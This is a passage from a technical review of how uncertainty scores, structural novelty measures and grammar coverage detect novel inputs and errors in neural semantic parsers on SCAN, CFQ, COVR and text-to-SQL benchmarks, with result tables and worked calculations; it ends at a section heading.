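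Lake and Baroni designed the split as a test of composition. One of their examples is "jump around left twice and walk opposite right thrice", which needs 16 actions for the first half and 9 for the second. Both halves occur in training, alone and joined to other phrases, but never together. Anyone who understands the two halves and the word "and" can work out the whole command.

According to *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation* (Newman, Hewitt and colleagues, 2020), about 80% of the test commands also include a phrase like "walk around left thrice", which needs 24 actions by itself and so never occurs in training. Checking commands against a list of familiar word pairs would catch every novel command in the "jump" split but miss this phrase, because "around left" and "left thrice" both occur in training. The length split therefore combines two kinds of novelty, new phrases and unusually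 long programs, and a detector may respond to either.

### Detection results

The test set has about 1,500 familiar commands and 3,900 novel ones. The table gives AUROC and then FPR90, as percentages.

| Method | Average entropy | Summed NLL |
|---|---|---|
| One transformer | 79.8 / 61.5 | 88.4 / 32.7 |
| One GRU parser | 93.6 / 20.0 | 97.7 / 6.6 |
| One transformer, MC dropout | 78.5 / 62.1 | 85.3 / 43.1 |
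| One GRU parser, MC dropout | 88.8 / 29.0 | 93.0 / 18.3 |
| Five transformers | 93.0 / 22.8 | 96.0 / 14.9 |
| Five GRU parsers | 94.6 / 14.0 | 97.0 / 7.9 |
| One of each, MC dropout | 89.3 / 29.5 | 92.7 / 21.8 |
| Three of each | 97.3 / 5.7 | 98.3 / 4.4 |

A threshold on the transformer's average entropy that catches 90% of the long commands also flags about 920 of the 1,500 familiar ones. A threshold on the GRU parser's summed NLL that catches the same share flags about 100. The transformer gets every long command wrong and nearly every familiar one right, so its average entropy also predicts errors poorly.

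The GRU parser gets 12.1% of the novel commands right. A score that perfectly separated its errors from its correct translations, but carried no other information, would have an AUROC of about 94% for detecting novelty. Summed NLL has a higher AUROC, so it must also be high on some of the long commands that the parser translates correctly.

MC dropout usually helped on the other splits but not on this one. It left the transformer's average entropy almost unchanged and made the other three single-network results worse, raising the GRU parser's FPR90 from 6.6% to 18.3% with summed NLL. Lukovnikov and colleagues do not explain this. Dropout may have failed to help because it rescores a program the parser has already generated, so it cannot supply actions missing from the end. That does not explain why it made results worse.

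Ensembles recovered much of the loss. Using five transformers reduced the FPR90 of average entropy from 61.5% to 22.8%, though a single GRU parser still did better than this ensemble on both scores. The mixed ensemble had the best results, but with summed NLL it was only slightly better than one GRU parser (4.4% against 6.6%) and used six times as many networks.

An ensemble may help partly by changing where the program ends, because it averages the networks' probabilities at every step. Suppose three transformers give the end token a probability of 0.9 and three GRU parsers give it 0.05. The average is 0.475, so the ensemble continues the program if a single action has the remaining 0.525. This explanation is a conjecture, since the study gives no output lengths for ensembles.

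### How an early stop removes evidence

At every step, the parser chooses between writing another action and ending the program with the end token. For "jump around left thrice", it may begin correctly by alternating LTURN and JUMP. After 16 actions, it has written the complete program for "jump around left twice", a training command. If it chooses the end token at this point, the program is wrong even though every part of it is familiar from training.

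If every token has an NLL of 0.02, the full program of 24 actions and an end token has a summed NLL of 0.50. The shortened program, which is missing eight of those actions, has a summed NLL of 0.34, the same as "jump around left twice" at the same confidence. The omission therefore lowers the sum enough to make the novel command look like a familiar one.

Averaging can also hide uncertainty about when to stop. If the parser gives the end token and the next action a probability of 0.5 each, the entropy at that step is 0.69. But if the other 16 steps are certain, the average over the program is only 0.04. Summed NLL would still be 0.69, as would maximum token entropy, which Lukovnikov and colleagues did not report.

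They plotted program lengths, and the transformer produced shorter programs than the GRU parser, as this explanation requires. But they did not report uncertainty separately for short and long outputs, so there is no direct evidence that the commands with shortened programs were the ones the detector missed.

Summed NLL has an unusual advantage on this split. If a parser always wrote programs of the right length, counting actions would detect novelty perfectly, since familiar commands require at most 22 actions and novel ones at least 24. A high AUROC for a summed score may therefore reflect program length more than the parser's uncertainty. Summed NLL does better than average entropy in all eight rows of the table, whereas on CFQ it did worse with all eight methods.

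Research on language models has found similar effects. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) proves that AUROC comparisons are skewed when the uncertainty score and the measure of correctness share a bias, such as a dependence on length. On the SCAN split, the label "novel" depends on length. Length can still be useful evidence. In *UMAS* (2026), which studies systems made of several language models, response length alone predicted errors with an AUROC of 66.3%, but only 56.0% among responses of similar length.

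### Why parsers stop early

Newman and colleagues tested the stopping decision separately from the choice of actions. They blocked the end token so the parser couldn't stop, then cut the program at the correct length. On the standard length split, this raised a transformer's accuracy from 0% to 53%. Lake and Baroni had done a similar test with recurrent networks, which raised the accuracy of their best one, a small GRU parser, from 20.8% to 60.2%.

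These figures probably overstate how well the parsers interpret commands, because determining when to stop is part of the composition for many of the test commands. To translate "jump around left thrice", a decoder can keep repeating LTURN JUMP, and if it is given the correct length, it will stop in the right place without using the word "thrice". Newman and colleagues observed this kind of repetition in parsers trained without any end token.

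Lake and Baroni also found that, for almost every error, their network gave its wrong program a higher probability than the correct one, so a more thorough search for the most probable program would not have helped.

*The Devil is in the Detail* (Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021) identified absolute position encoding as the main cause of transformers ending their output too early. An absolute encoding marks each token's position counted from the start. No training program in the length split has more than 22 actions, so the decoder can learn to stop based on position rather than on what the command still requires. A relative encoding represents the distance between tokens. The paper compared the two encodings on versions of the split with different maximum training lengths. The table gives the median accuracy over five runs on the longer commands.

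| Transformer | Up to 22 actions in training | Up to 24 | Up to 26 | Up to 27 | Up to 30 | Up to 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute, correct length supplied (Newman and colleagues) | 53% | 51% | 76% | 74% | 78% | 97% |
| Absolute (Csordás and colleagues) | 0% | 4% | 29% | 30% | 24% | 0% |
| Relative (Csordás and colleagues) | 20% | 12% | 61% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Relative encoding solved the problem almost completely once training included programs of 27 actions, but not at the standard limit of 22. Csordás and colleagues attribute the remaining failures to combinations missing from training. Accuracy at the 22-action limit was 20%, which equals the share of test commands without the missing "around … thrice" phrase. The parser may have handled the commands that were only longer and failed on those with that phrase, but the published results do not show which commands it got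 right.

It is less clear why the GRU parser produces longer programs. A GRU has no position vectors, but recurrent networks can still track length. In *Halting in Recurrent Sequence Models*, Dräger (2026) trained simple recurrent networks to copy a sequence two, three or four times and then stop. The networks' internal states encoded how many tokens were left. When Dräger shifted a state towards the state for one fewer copy, the network stopped one copy early and produced the whole shortened output correctly for 94.4% of new sequences.

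A countdown set by the command would continue past 22 actions more easily than a rule based on position. If the GRU parser learned such a countdown, that could explain its longer outputs. But Dräger did not test GRUs, SCAN or counts beyond those in training. Not all recurrent parsers avoid the problem, either. Newman and colleagues trained an LSTM, another recurrent network, on the standard split, and it got only 16% right.

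### Position encoding and detection

Lukovnikov and colleagues also trained a transformer with relative position encoding, which was less biased towards short programs. With average entropy, AUROC rose from 79.8% to 86.0% and FPR90 fell from 61.5% to 41.1%. This closed about half the gap to the GRU parser, which had an AUROC of 93.6% and an FPR90 of 20.0%. The result is the best evidence that position encoding affects detection, but it does not isolate the effect of deciding when to stop, because a new encoding changes how the network processes the whole program.

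They argue that output length cannot be the whole explanation, because the GRU parser also does better on average entropy, which divides by the number of tokens. This is reasonable, but dividing by length does not remove every effect of length. *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues, 2025) found that length biases remain even in normalized scores in translation, summarization and question answering.

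Early stopping could lower average entropy as well as summed NLL. The original transformer used learned position vectors, and *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) notes that these are undefined beyond the training length. A decoder that continued into untrained positions might become much less certain there, which would raise even its average entropy, while one that stopped early would never reach those positions.

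Two experiments could separate these effects. One would force each parser to produce a program of the correct length and then compute its entropy. The other would apply Vashurin and colleagues' correction, which predicts the uncertainty score from output length and subtracts that prediction from the actual score. If the GRU parser still did better, something other than output length would have to be the cause. No one appears to have run either experiment on this split.

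Later work has changed what is known about position encoding, but it measured accuracy rather than detection. *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues, 2023) compared five options on ten tasks, including SCAN. Transformers with no position encoding did best overall, about level with those using T5's relative encoding. Rotary encoding, which rotates a token's vectors by an angle that depends on its position, did nearly as badly as absolute encoding. The rotary result matters because modern language models typically use that encoding, according to *Progress Ratio Embeddings* (2025).

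Absolute encoding may have done poorly in that comparison because the test used positions that never occurred in training. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) gives this explanation and finds that absolute encoding can do better than no encoding when training covers every position. Shimizu, Taniguchi and Matsuo (2026), in *Position Encoding with Random Float Sampling Enhances Length Generalization of Transformers*, apply a similar idea by drawing position values at random during training, so that longer inputs do not bring unfamiliar values. Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) found in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* that no single choice of encoding suits every task and that current theory does not explain why.

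The transformer architecture can handle SCAN. *ALTA* (2024) describes a hand-written SCAN program that compiles into a transformer with 13 attention heads, so the failures come from the solutions that training finds. *Position as Probability* (Lee, 2025) reports near-perfect accuracy on the length split with a learned relative encoding, but its training programs first spell out intermediate steps, writing "walk around left thrice" as three copies of "walk around left", which makes the composition easier.

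Pretrained parsers may depend less on the choice of encoding. In a preliminary test, Kazemnejad and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained models of about a billion parameters on their tasks, and the encodings performed identically. They attribute this to pretraining on texts much longer than any test example. Pretrained parsers may therefore not show the large detection gap found between the 2021 parsers, even if they also sometimes stop too early.

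Wrong programs were also too short on the first MCD split of CFQ, by about 20% according to Keysers and colleagues, most often because the parser had left out a clause. The correct test programs in that split are on average about 37% longer than the training programs. Shortening them by a fifth would leave them only about 10% longer, so summed NLL would lose most of its length advantage. This may help explain why summed NLL did worse than average entropy on CFQ, although the estimate combines results from different parsers and ignores that errors were more common on longer questions.

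## Predicting failure from program structures absent in training

Uncertainty scores detect novelty only through its effect on the parser's probabilities. Bogin, Gupta and Berant (2022), in *Unobserved Local Structures Make Compositional Generalization Hard*, measured novelty directly by comparing the correct program with the training programs. On five datasets, their best scores separated the questions that parsers got right from those they got wrong with an AUROC of 78.4% to 93.3%. The score shows which kind of novelty makes parsers fail, but a working system can't use it because it doesn't have the correct program. Several researchers have tried checks that need only the question or the parser's output.

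### Local structures and the easiness score

Bogin and colleagues represent each program as a graph whose nodes are functions and values. Edges join each function to its arguments and neighbouring arguments of the same function to each other. A local structure is a connected piece of this graph with two to four nodes. A two-node structure is either a parent and its child or two neighbouring siblings. Larger structures include a chain from grandparent to grandchild and a parent with two neighbouring children.

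A new structure may be easy if the training data contain a similar one. Identical structures have a similarity of 1. If two structures have the same shape and differ in exactly one node, their similarity is that of the two symbols at that node. All other pairs have a similarity of 0.

Two symbols are similar if they have the same neighbours in the training programs. Let N_c(m) be the set of symbols that occur next to symbol m in role c, where the roles are parent, child, left sibling and right sibling. Then:

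sim(m₁, m₂) = average over c of |N_c(m₁) ∩ N_c(m₂)| / |N_c(m₁) ∪ N_c(m₂)|

The average leaves out any role that is empty for both symbols. To score a program, Bogin and colleagues find the closest training match for each of its structures and keep the worst of these values:

easiness = min over structures s in the program of (max over training structures t of sim(s, t))

For a small example, suppose the training data contain three questions:

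| Question | Program |
|---|---|
| How many cities are in Texas? | `count(city(texas))` |
| How many rivers are in Texas? | `count(river(texas))` |
| What is the largest city in Texas? | `largest(city(texas))` |

A user then asks for the largest river in Texas, which needs `largest(river(texas))`. The only new two-node structure is `largest`–`river`. One close match is `largest`–`city`, which differs in a single node, so we compare `river` with `city`. The parents of `river` are {`count`} and those of `city` are {`count`, `largest`}, an overlap of 1/2. Both have {`texas`} as their only child, an overlap of 1. Neither has siblings, so their similarity is 0.75. The other close match, `count`–`river`, also gives 0.75. The remaining structures all occur in training and score 1, so the easiness is 0.75.

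Without the first training question, `river` and `city` would share no parent, and the easiness would fall to 0.5 even though every symbol would still be familiar.

### Results on five datasets

Bogin and colleagues fine-tuned the base and large versions of T5 and BART. They chose datasets on which parsers do well under a random split, so that most errors would come from new combinations. COVR contains generated questions and statements about animals in a scene. Overnight covers several domains, and its questions are either generated or paraphrased by people. The researchers count these two versions as separate datasets in some comparisons. Schema2QA has generated questions about people, and ATIS has questions written in ordinary language about flights.

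No test program occurred in training. The researchers made 124 splits of COVR by holding out pairs of grammar rules, and used template splits for the other datasets. They then predicted whether most of the four models would parse a question correctly. The AUROC therefore measures error detection among novel inputs, which Lukovnikov and colleagues did not test.

| Score | COVR | Overnight, generated | Overnight, paraphrased | Schema2QA | ATIS |
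|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-node structures | 93.3 | 84.6 | 67.9 | 78.9 | 75.8 |
| Up to three nodes | 93.1 | 91.0 | 74.8 | 81.6 | 78.7 |
| Up to four nodes | 92.1 | 88.0 | 78.4 | 79.9 | 81.4 |
| Two nodes, no sibling links | 91.9 | 78.0 | 65.8 | 75.9 | 67.7 |
| Two nodes, no parent links | 77.2 | 69.6 | 59.7 | 61.0 | 64.1 |
| Two nodes, exact matches only | 85.1 | 82.3 | 67.2 | 79.0 | 73.5 |
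| Adjacent symbols in the program text | 88.5 | 58.2 | 52.4 | 69.7 | 69.9 |
| Program length | 49.7 | 45.9 | 55.3 | 43.4 | 47.4 |

The range of 78.4% to 93.3% uses the best structure size for each dataset, which an operator wouldn't know in advance. Using structures of up to four nodes for every dataset gives almost the same range, 78.4% to 92.1%. Program length predicts failure no better than guessing. Pairs of adjacent symbols do much worse than graph structures on Overnight, even though the parsers read and write programs as flat sequences. A function and its second argument can be far apart in the text but directly connected in the graph.

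Removing parent links hurts prediction more than removing sibling links on every dataset. Allowing for similar structures raises the AUROC on COVR from 85.1% to 93.3% but makes little difference on the other datasets. Bogin and colleagues attribute the gain on COVR to its splits, which often put some members of a family of similar symbols in training and the others in the test set.

The researchers also tested the idea by building new splits. On COVR, average accuracy was 94.6% on template splits but 19.7% when the test programs contained parent–child pairs with no close match in training. When they left about half of the similar pairs in training, accuracy was 92.6%. On Overnight, the corresponding figures were 54.2%, 8.4% and 38.6%. This is stronger evidence than the correlations because the researchers changed what the parser could learn from.

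Errors also tend to begin at the new structures. Among COVR programs that contained a new two-node structure and that the model got wrong, 76.5% had their first wrong token exactly where the model had to complete such a structure. The figure was 28.4% to 45.1% on the other datasets. *Compositional Generalization and Natural Language Variation* (Shaw, Chang and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar pattern for T5-Base on GeoQuery, a set of questions about US geography. In 52 of 201 wrong programs, the first error came where the correct symbol would have completed a three-symbol sequence that never occurred in training. If the parser is also uncertain at that step, maximum token entropy should reveal it better than average entropy over the whole program. Neither study measured entropy, so this is a prediction.

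Bogin and colleagues also did not compare their score with the parsers' own confidence, so it is not known which would have predicted these errors better. The score does not depend on the wording of the question. That probably explains part of its weaker results on ATIS and paraphrased Overnight, where ambiguity and unusual phrasing cause errors too.

### Rare structures

The easiness score treats a structure that occurs once in training like one that occurs a thousand times, but other work suggests that the number of occurrences matters. Shaw and colleagues found that 53% of T5-Base's errors on GeoQuery were on programs containing a symbol that occurred in only one training example, though they do not say how common such symbols were among the programs it got right. In *Structurally Diverse Sampling for Sample-Efficient Training and Comprehensive Evaluation*, Gupta, Singh and Gardner (2022)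 chose training examples to include many different program subtrees of up to four nodes. This beat random selection in nine of ten comparisons. The chosen sets covered rare subtrees better and had weaker accidental correlations between subtrees.

Chang, Park and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled experiment in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*. They trained a small GPT-2 model on an artificial task in which a random table turns two symbols into a hidden value, and another table combines that value with a third symbol to give the answer. Two symbol pairs with the same hidden value are interchangeable, and the model can learn this from examples where both pairs give the same answer with the same third symbol. With 5,000 training examples, every test combination of familiar parts had at least one such piece of evidence. But even with 10,000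 examples, the model improved late and slowly on combinations with little evidence, and much faster on those with more. A yes-or-no check of whether a structure appears in training would miss this difference.

In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) also found a gradual effect when they trained transformers to carry out sequences of operations such as sorting and filtering a string. Accuracy fell steadily as the operations' positions and neighbours differed more between training and test. Models trained only on final results did well on new sequences mainly when those sequences computed the same function as a training sequence. The researchers therefore argue that a combination should count as new only if its function is new. That definition suits models that execute programs better than it suits semantic parsers, which only have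 to write them. Two SQL queries can return the same rows but require the parser to produce quite different structures.

### Agreement between models

The four models in the study by Bogin and colleagues mostly succeeded and failed on the same questions. The table compares how often all four were right or all four were wrong with how often this would happen if each model kept its accuracy but made its errors independently.

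| Dataset | All four agree | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| COVR | 82.5% | 57.1% |
| Overnight, generated | 86.8% | 15.8% |
| Overnight, paraphrased | 76.9% | 29.3% |
| Schema2QA | 75.3% | 47.0% |
| ATIS | 85.6% | 36.7% |

Difficulty therefore depends mostly on the question and the training data. The same questions may also be hard for much larger models. In *Diverse Demonstrations Improve In-context Compositional Generalization* (Levy, Bogin and Berant, 2022), a fine-tuned T5 did worst on the questions that Codex, a large language model for code, got wrong with two prompting methods.

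This limits how much an ensemble can improve accuracy. On paraphrased Overnight, the models' average accuracy was about 27% and all four agreed in 76.9% of cases, which implies that all four failed on more than half of the questions. Voting can't produce a right answer on those questions because none of the outputs is correct.

An ensemble might still detect these errors. The models get the same examples right and wrong, but their wrong programs may differ. In one example, the correct program had `exists` as an argument of `or`, a pair missing from training. All four models wrote the program correctly up to `exists`. T5-Base then wrote `there`, BART-Base wrote the fragment `ists`, T5-Large wrote `eq` and BART-Large wrote `with_relation`.

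An ensemble that averaged four confident but conflicting choices like these would have high entropy at that step, even if each model had low entropy. T5 and BART divide text into tokens differently, so a system would have to compare their finished programs or combine models of one type. Such conflicts between models may be one reason ensembles detected novel inputs better than single networks on SCAN and CFQ. However, Bogin and colleagues do not report how often the models' wrong programs differed. If all the models replaced a new structure with the same familiar one, an ensemble would produce the wrong program with high confidence.

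Zheng and Lapata used disagreement to build their translation test set in *Real-World Compositional Generalization with Disentangled Sequence-to-Sequence Learning*, but they first filtered the sentences by structure. They removed sentences with words that occurred fewer than three times in training. For each remaining sentence, they found the smallest number of familiar word sequences that could make it up and divided that number by the sentence's length. A sentence that needs a separate sequence for almost every word therefore scores higher than one made of two long familiar phrases. They kept the 60,000 highest-scoring sentences and ranked those by disagreement.

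Sentences with the same structure score can differ considerably in disagreement. "Please report all changes here" and "you have disabled your javascript" both scored 0.83 on structure, but disagreement was 0.054 for the first and 0.274 for the second. Zheng and Lapata discarded the sentences with the most disagreement because they were barely legible, full of typos and abbreviations. In ordinary text, then, a high disagreement score may indicate noise as easily as a new combination.

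### Familiar programs that hide new questions

A deployed parser has only its own output, so easiness can be computed only on the predicted program. This fails if the parser replaces the new structure with a familiar one. In the Texas example, a parser asked for the largest river might output `largest(city(texas))`. Every structure in that program occurs in training, so its easiness is 1, although the answer is wrong.

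Oren and colleagues measured how often parsers make such substitutions. They classified the errors on template splits of four text-to-SQL datasets:

| Parser | Template from training | New template | Invalid syntax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic sequence-to-sequence | 75.7% | 19.6% | 4.7% |
| With pretrained word vectors and a record of which words it has used | 40.5% | 41.3% | 18.1% |
| Choosing grammar rules | 26.2% | 70.4% | 3.4% |

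How often a parser's output hides novelty by reusing a template from training depends on the type of parser. Three quarters of the basic parser's wrong programs had a training template, so their structures were all familiar, apart from names and values. The parser that chose grammar rules reused training templates much less often, but its accuracy on new templates was also low, at 14.1%.

Flagging new templates would not solve the problem either. On a template split, every correct program has a new template, so the check would flag all the correct programs and less than a quarter of the basic parser's wrong ones. The opposite rule, flagging familiar templates, would work well on this test set only because no correct program in the set has a familiar template. In ordinary use, that rule would flag most of the correct answers.

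A syntax check can catch some wrong programs without any uncertainty score. In the `exists` example, it would catch that `ists` is not an operation and that `eq` received one argument instead of two.

Levy and colleagues indirectly measure what a system loses by using predicted structures. They wanted to prompt Codex with worked examples that contained all the local structures of the correct program. Since a system would not know that program in advance, they took the structures from programs predicted by a fine-tuned T5. For comparison, they also chose examples that covered the words of the question, or took the structures from the correct program itself. The test requests combined calendar events with an organization chart, such as a request for a meeting with someone's manager.

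| Combined requests in training | Words of the question | Guessed structures | Correct structures |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.3% | 0.3% | 40.7% |
| 8 | 51.0% | 53.3% | 77.3% |
| 32 | 69.7% | 73.5% | 75.3% |

With no combined requests in training, T5 got every test request wrong. The structures it predicted were useless for choosing examples, while the words of the question worked nearly as well as the correct program. With 32 combined requests in training, the predicted structures worked almost as well as the correct ones. The experiment did not test detection, but it suggests that predicted programs are least informative when the combination is newest.

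### Checks on the question and grammar coverage

Scoring the question alone avoids this problem because the parser can't alter the question. In *Characterizing and Measuring Linguistic Dataset Drift*, Chang, Halder and colleagues (2023) combined measures of how unusual a text's words, word meanings and part-of-speech sequences are relative to the training data. They trained a model on telephone conversations to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then tested it on fiction. The combined measures predicted individual errors with an AUROC of only 53.2%, compared with 70.2% for the distance between the model's internal vectors for the new text and for its training texts. This is only weak evidence against checking the question, since they did not test semantic parsing and their data differed in topic and style as well as structure. The part-of-speech measure could also miss a new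 combination that uses an ordinary sequence of nouns and verbs.

Grammar coverage is a more direct check. Shaw and colleagues built a grammar from the training pairs. Each rule in it matches a piece of a question to a piece of a program. For SCAN, one rule translates "X thrice" as X X X. Their algorithm starts with one rule for each training pair. It then repeatedly adds a more general rule that makes others unnecessary, as long as the grammar becomes simpler overall and can still produce every training example. A question is covered if these rules can build a program for it.

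On an MCD-style split of GeoQuery, the grammar covered 43.7% of the test questions, and its programs for them were right 94.1% of the time. T5-Base got 54.3% of the whole test set right. A system that answered only the covered questions would therefore be accurate but leave more than half of the test set unanswered. On Spider, a text-to-SQL dataset, the grammar covered at most 1.5% of the questions on any split. SQL often spreads the meaning of one phrase over several clauses, which the grammar's rules handle badly.

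Coverage also gives some indication of whether a neural parser will succeed. *Improving Compositional Generalization with Latent Structure and Data Augmentation* (2021) used a later version of the grammar and reported T5-Base's accuracy separately for covered and uncovered questions. The last column shows the AUROC we calculated from these figures for a detector that flags every uncovered question as a likely error. The last two rows are for the combined calendar requests.

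| Test set | Questions covered | T5 accuracy, covered | T5 accuracy, uncovered | AUROC for errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeoQuery, template split | 61.0% | 93.1% | 71.6% | 70% |
| GeoQuery, MCD-style split | 44.3% | 88.4% | 53.8% | 70% |
| GeoQuery, length split | 29.0% | 51.2% | 35.4% | 57% |
| Calendar, 8 in training | 6.6% | 52.3% | 33.4% | 53% |
| Calendar, 32 in training | 13.0% | 74.4% | 56.7% | 54% |

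T5 was more accurate on covered questions in every row, but as an error detector, coverage is moderately useful on two of the GeoQuery splits and nearly useless on the calendar requests, where it flags almost everything. On SCAN it flags nothing, because the grammar of Shaw and colleagues covered every test command, including those in the MCD splits, on which T5-Base was right only 15.4% of the time. Coverage measures whether the training data contain enough information to work out the answer, but a neural parser may not have learned how to do so. The grammar got all of these SCAN commands right, so comparing its programs with T5's would have exposed every error. Shaw and colleagues instead returned the grammar's program whenever it produced one.

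Most questions about real databases lie outside such a grammar, so a trained detector may be more practical for them. *Error Detection for Text-to-SQL Semantic Parsing* (2023) describes a separate model that reads the structure of both the question and the predicted SQL. Such a model can catch a familiar but wrong query when, for example, the question mentions a river but the query retrieves cities. The detector did significantly better than the parsers' own uncertainty scores and also worked on parsers it had not seen in training. Similarly, Yao and Koller's discriminators caught errors that T5's confidence missed. However, the detector has its own training set, so a combination that is new to the parser may also be new to the detector.

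## Text-to-SQL with unseen query templates and longer queries

Uncertainty has been a less reliable guide to errors on human-written questions about real databases than on SCAN or CFQ. In *Confidence Estimation for Error Detection in Text-to-SQL Systems*, Somov and Tutubalina (2025) tested whether it could detect wrong SQL queries under four kinds of change between training and test. With T5-large, their rejection rule caught 62% of the wrong queries on unseen templates and 71% on EHRSQL, a clinical dataset. It also rejected many more correct queries on the unseen templates than on EHRSQL. They conclude that compositional shift makes errors harder to detect, but their figures only partly support this because the conditions also differ in dataset, error rate and kind of error.

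### Four test conditions

Three of the conditions use PAUQ, a corrected version of Spider. The correction reduced the number of reference queries that return nothing from 1,665 to 231, which matters because a wrong query that returns nothing is counted as correct when the reference query also returns nothing.

The first condition keeps Spider's original split, in which the test databases are absent from training. The other two PAUQ conditions use the same databases for training and testing. For the template split, the researchers replaced table names, column names and values with placeholders, giving templates such as `SELECT ATTRIBUTE FROM TABLE WHERE ATTRIBUTE = NUMERIC`. Finegan-Dollak and colleagues had masked only the values, so two queries that differed in one column name had different templates. The length split uses shorter queries for training and longer ones for testing, and every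 token in the test queries also appears in training.

EHRSQL, the fourth condition, consists of questions about hospital records. The database cannot answer some of the test questions, so any query a parser writes for them is wrong.

The parsers were T5-large, T5-3B, two versions of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, and DAIL-SQL, a system that shows GPT-4 the five most similar training questions with their queries. One version of Llama 3 had all its weights fine-tuned, while the other used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights.

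The study measures how well uncertainty scores detect errors. Every test question in the template and length splits is novel by design, so a score that responded only to novelty would be equally high for correct and incorrect queries and would fail to detect errors. A score could therefore do poorly on these splits and still be good at detecting novelty, which the study did not test.

### Scores and rejection rules

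For T5 and Llama 3, the researchers used maximum token entropy as the uncertainty score, reasoning that a query is only as good as its least certain token. DAIL-SQL uses GPT-4, whose interface does not provide the full distribution over tokens, so they scored its queries by average token log-probability (the negative of average NLL). Differences between DAIL-SQL and the other parsers may therefore partly reflect the different scores.

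A rejection rule turns the score u into a decision. The simplest is a threshold. The second, logistic regression, estimates the probability of an error and rejects the query if it exceeds 0.5:

P(error | u) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ₀ + θ₁u))

The third, a Gaussian mixture, assumes that the scores of right queries and those of wrong queries each follow a bell curve. It rejects a query when the curve for wrong queries, weighted by how common errors are, is higher at u:

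π₁ · N(u; μ₁, σ₁) > π₀ · N(u; μ₀, σ₀)

If the error curve is wider than the other curve, it can be higher at both ends, so this rule may reject a query because its uncertainty is unusually low.

Somov and Tutubalina fitted all three rules on part of the shifted test set and evaluated them on the rest, so the rule for unseen templates had already been adjusted to questions with unseen templates. Their results are optimistic in this respect, because an operator would rarely have such data. Lukovnikov and colleagues did not adjust their detectors this way on SCAN and CFQ. Of the three rules, the Gaussian mixture is the easiest to reproduce in practice, because fitting one usually requires only the scores, not the correct answers.

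### Results by condition

The table gives results for the Gaussian mixture, which had the best balance among the three rules. Each cell contains the parser's accuracy, then recall (the share of wrong queries the rule rejected), then the false discovery rate (FDR), all as percentages.

| Parser | New databases | Unseen templates | Longer queries | EHRSQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-large | 63.4 / 79.5 / 21.8 | 69.0 / 62.4 / 46.1 | 24.3 / 82.8 / 20.1 | 68.7 / 70.5 / 3.4 |
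| T5-3B | 70.9 / 81.6 / 44.4 | 73.8 / 60.8 / 33.5 | 28.2 / 85.2 / 17.0 | 71.2 / 91.9 / 8.6 |
| Llama 3, LoRA | 71.7 / 66.0 / 37.3 | 67.3 / 95.8 / 67.3 | 29.6 / 92.9 / 26.5 | 64.3 / 54.6 / 40.3 |
| Llama 3, all weights | 73.1 / 75.6 / 44.9 | 69.7 / 90.7 / 52.4 | 36.1 / 88.0 / 34.2 | 64.0 / 68.8 / 13.1 |
| GPT-4 with DAIL-SQL | 76.5 / 98.2 / 57.7 | 86.0 / 86.8 / 84.6 | 66.4 / 85.4 / 63.6 | 54.2 / 79.3 / 10.5 |

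New templates were not especially hard to parse. Three of the five parsers were more accurate on them than on new databases, and DAIL-SQL got 86% right. Longer queries were much harder for the fine-tuned parsers.

The other two rules rejected every query in 13 of their 40 combinations of parser and condition. This is understandable on the length split, where most of the fine-tuned parsers' queries are wrong. But logistic regression also rejected all of Llama 3's queries on new databases, although more than 70% were right. A standard logistic regression with an uninformative score would have accepted them all, and the paper does not explain the difference. On EHRSQL, logistic regression again rejected everything from the fully fine-tuned Llama 3, while the Gaussian mixture, using the same scores, caught 68.8% of the errors with an FDR of 13.1%. Some of the bad results therefore come from the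 rules and are weak evidence about entropy.

Results on the template split also varied greatly between training runs. For T5-large, accuracy minus FDR averaged 22.9 points over three runs with a standard deviation of 24 points, so one run must have done far better than the others. With this much variation, the gap between T5-large and T5-3B on this split is weak evidence of a real difference between the models.

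### Two meanings of the false discovery rate

The paper defines FDR as one minus precision, so FDR is the share of rejected queries that were correct. It then subtracts FDR from accuracy to get "Result EX", the accuracy that remains after rejection. That subtraction only makes sense if FDR is the share of all questions for which the rule rejected a correct query. FDR does not exceed accuracy in any of the 60 published rows. This must be true if FDR is a share of all questions, but it would also be true if FDR is a share of rejected queries and no rule did worse than rejecting at random.

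For T5-large on unseen templates, whether the rule helps depends on how FDR is defined. Of 1,000 questions, the parser gets 690 right and 310 wrong, and the rule rejects 193 of the wrong queries. If FDR is one minus precision, the rule also rejects 165 right queries, and the accuracy of the remaining answers rises from 69% to 82%. If FDR is a share of all questions, the rule rejects 461 right queries and accuracy falls to 66%, so users would be better off without it. On EHRSQL, the definition hardly matters. The rule rejects 221 of 313 wrong queries and either 8 or 34 right ones, and accuracy rises to about 88% in both cases.

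Under the first meaning, FDR also depends heavily on the parser's accuracy, because rejecting at random gives an FDR equal to that accuracy. T5-large's FDR is 20.1% on longer queries, where random rejection would give 24.3%, and 21.8% on new databases, where random rejection would give 63.4%.

To compare conditions with different error rates, we need the share of right queries that the rule rejected. With accuracy a, recall r and FDR f, this share is:

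If FDR is one minus precision: r(1 − a)f / ((1 − f)a)

If FDR is a share of all questions: f / a

The next table shows the results averaged over the five parsers. A rule that rejected queries at random would reject equal percentages of the wrong and right queries.

| Condition | Wrong queries rejected | Right queries rejected, first meaning | Right queries rejected, second meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
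| New databases | 80% | 24% | 57% |
| Unseen templates | 79% | 50% | 77% |
| Longer queries | 87% | 69% | 85% |
| EHRSQL | 73% | 8% | 24% |

On average, the two compositional conditions come last under both meanings, even after allowing for error rates. Under the first meaning, uncertainty was still informative on unseen templates, but much less so on longer queries. Under the second, the rule was barely better than chance on these conditions.

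### Unanswerable questions in EHRSQL

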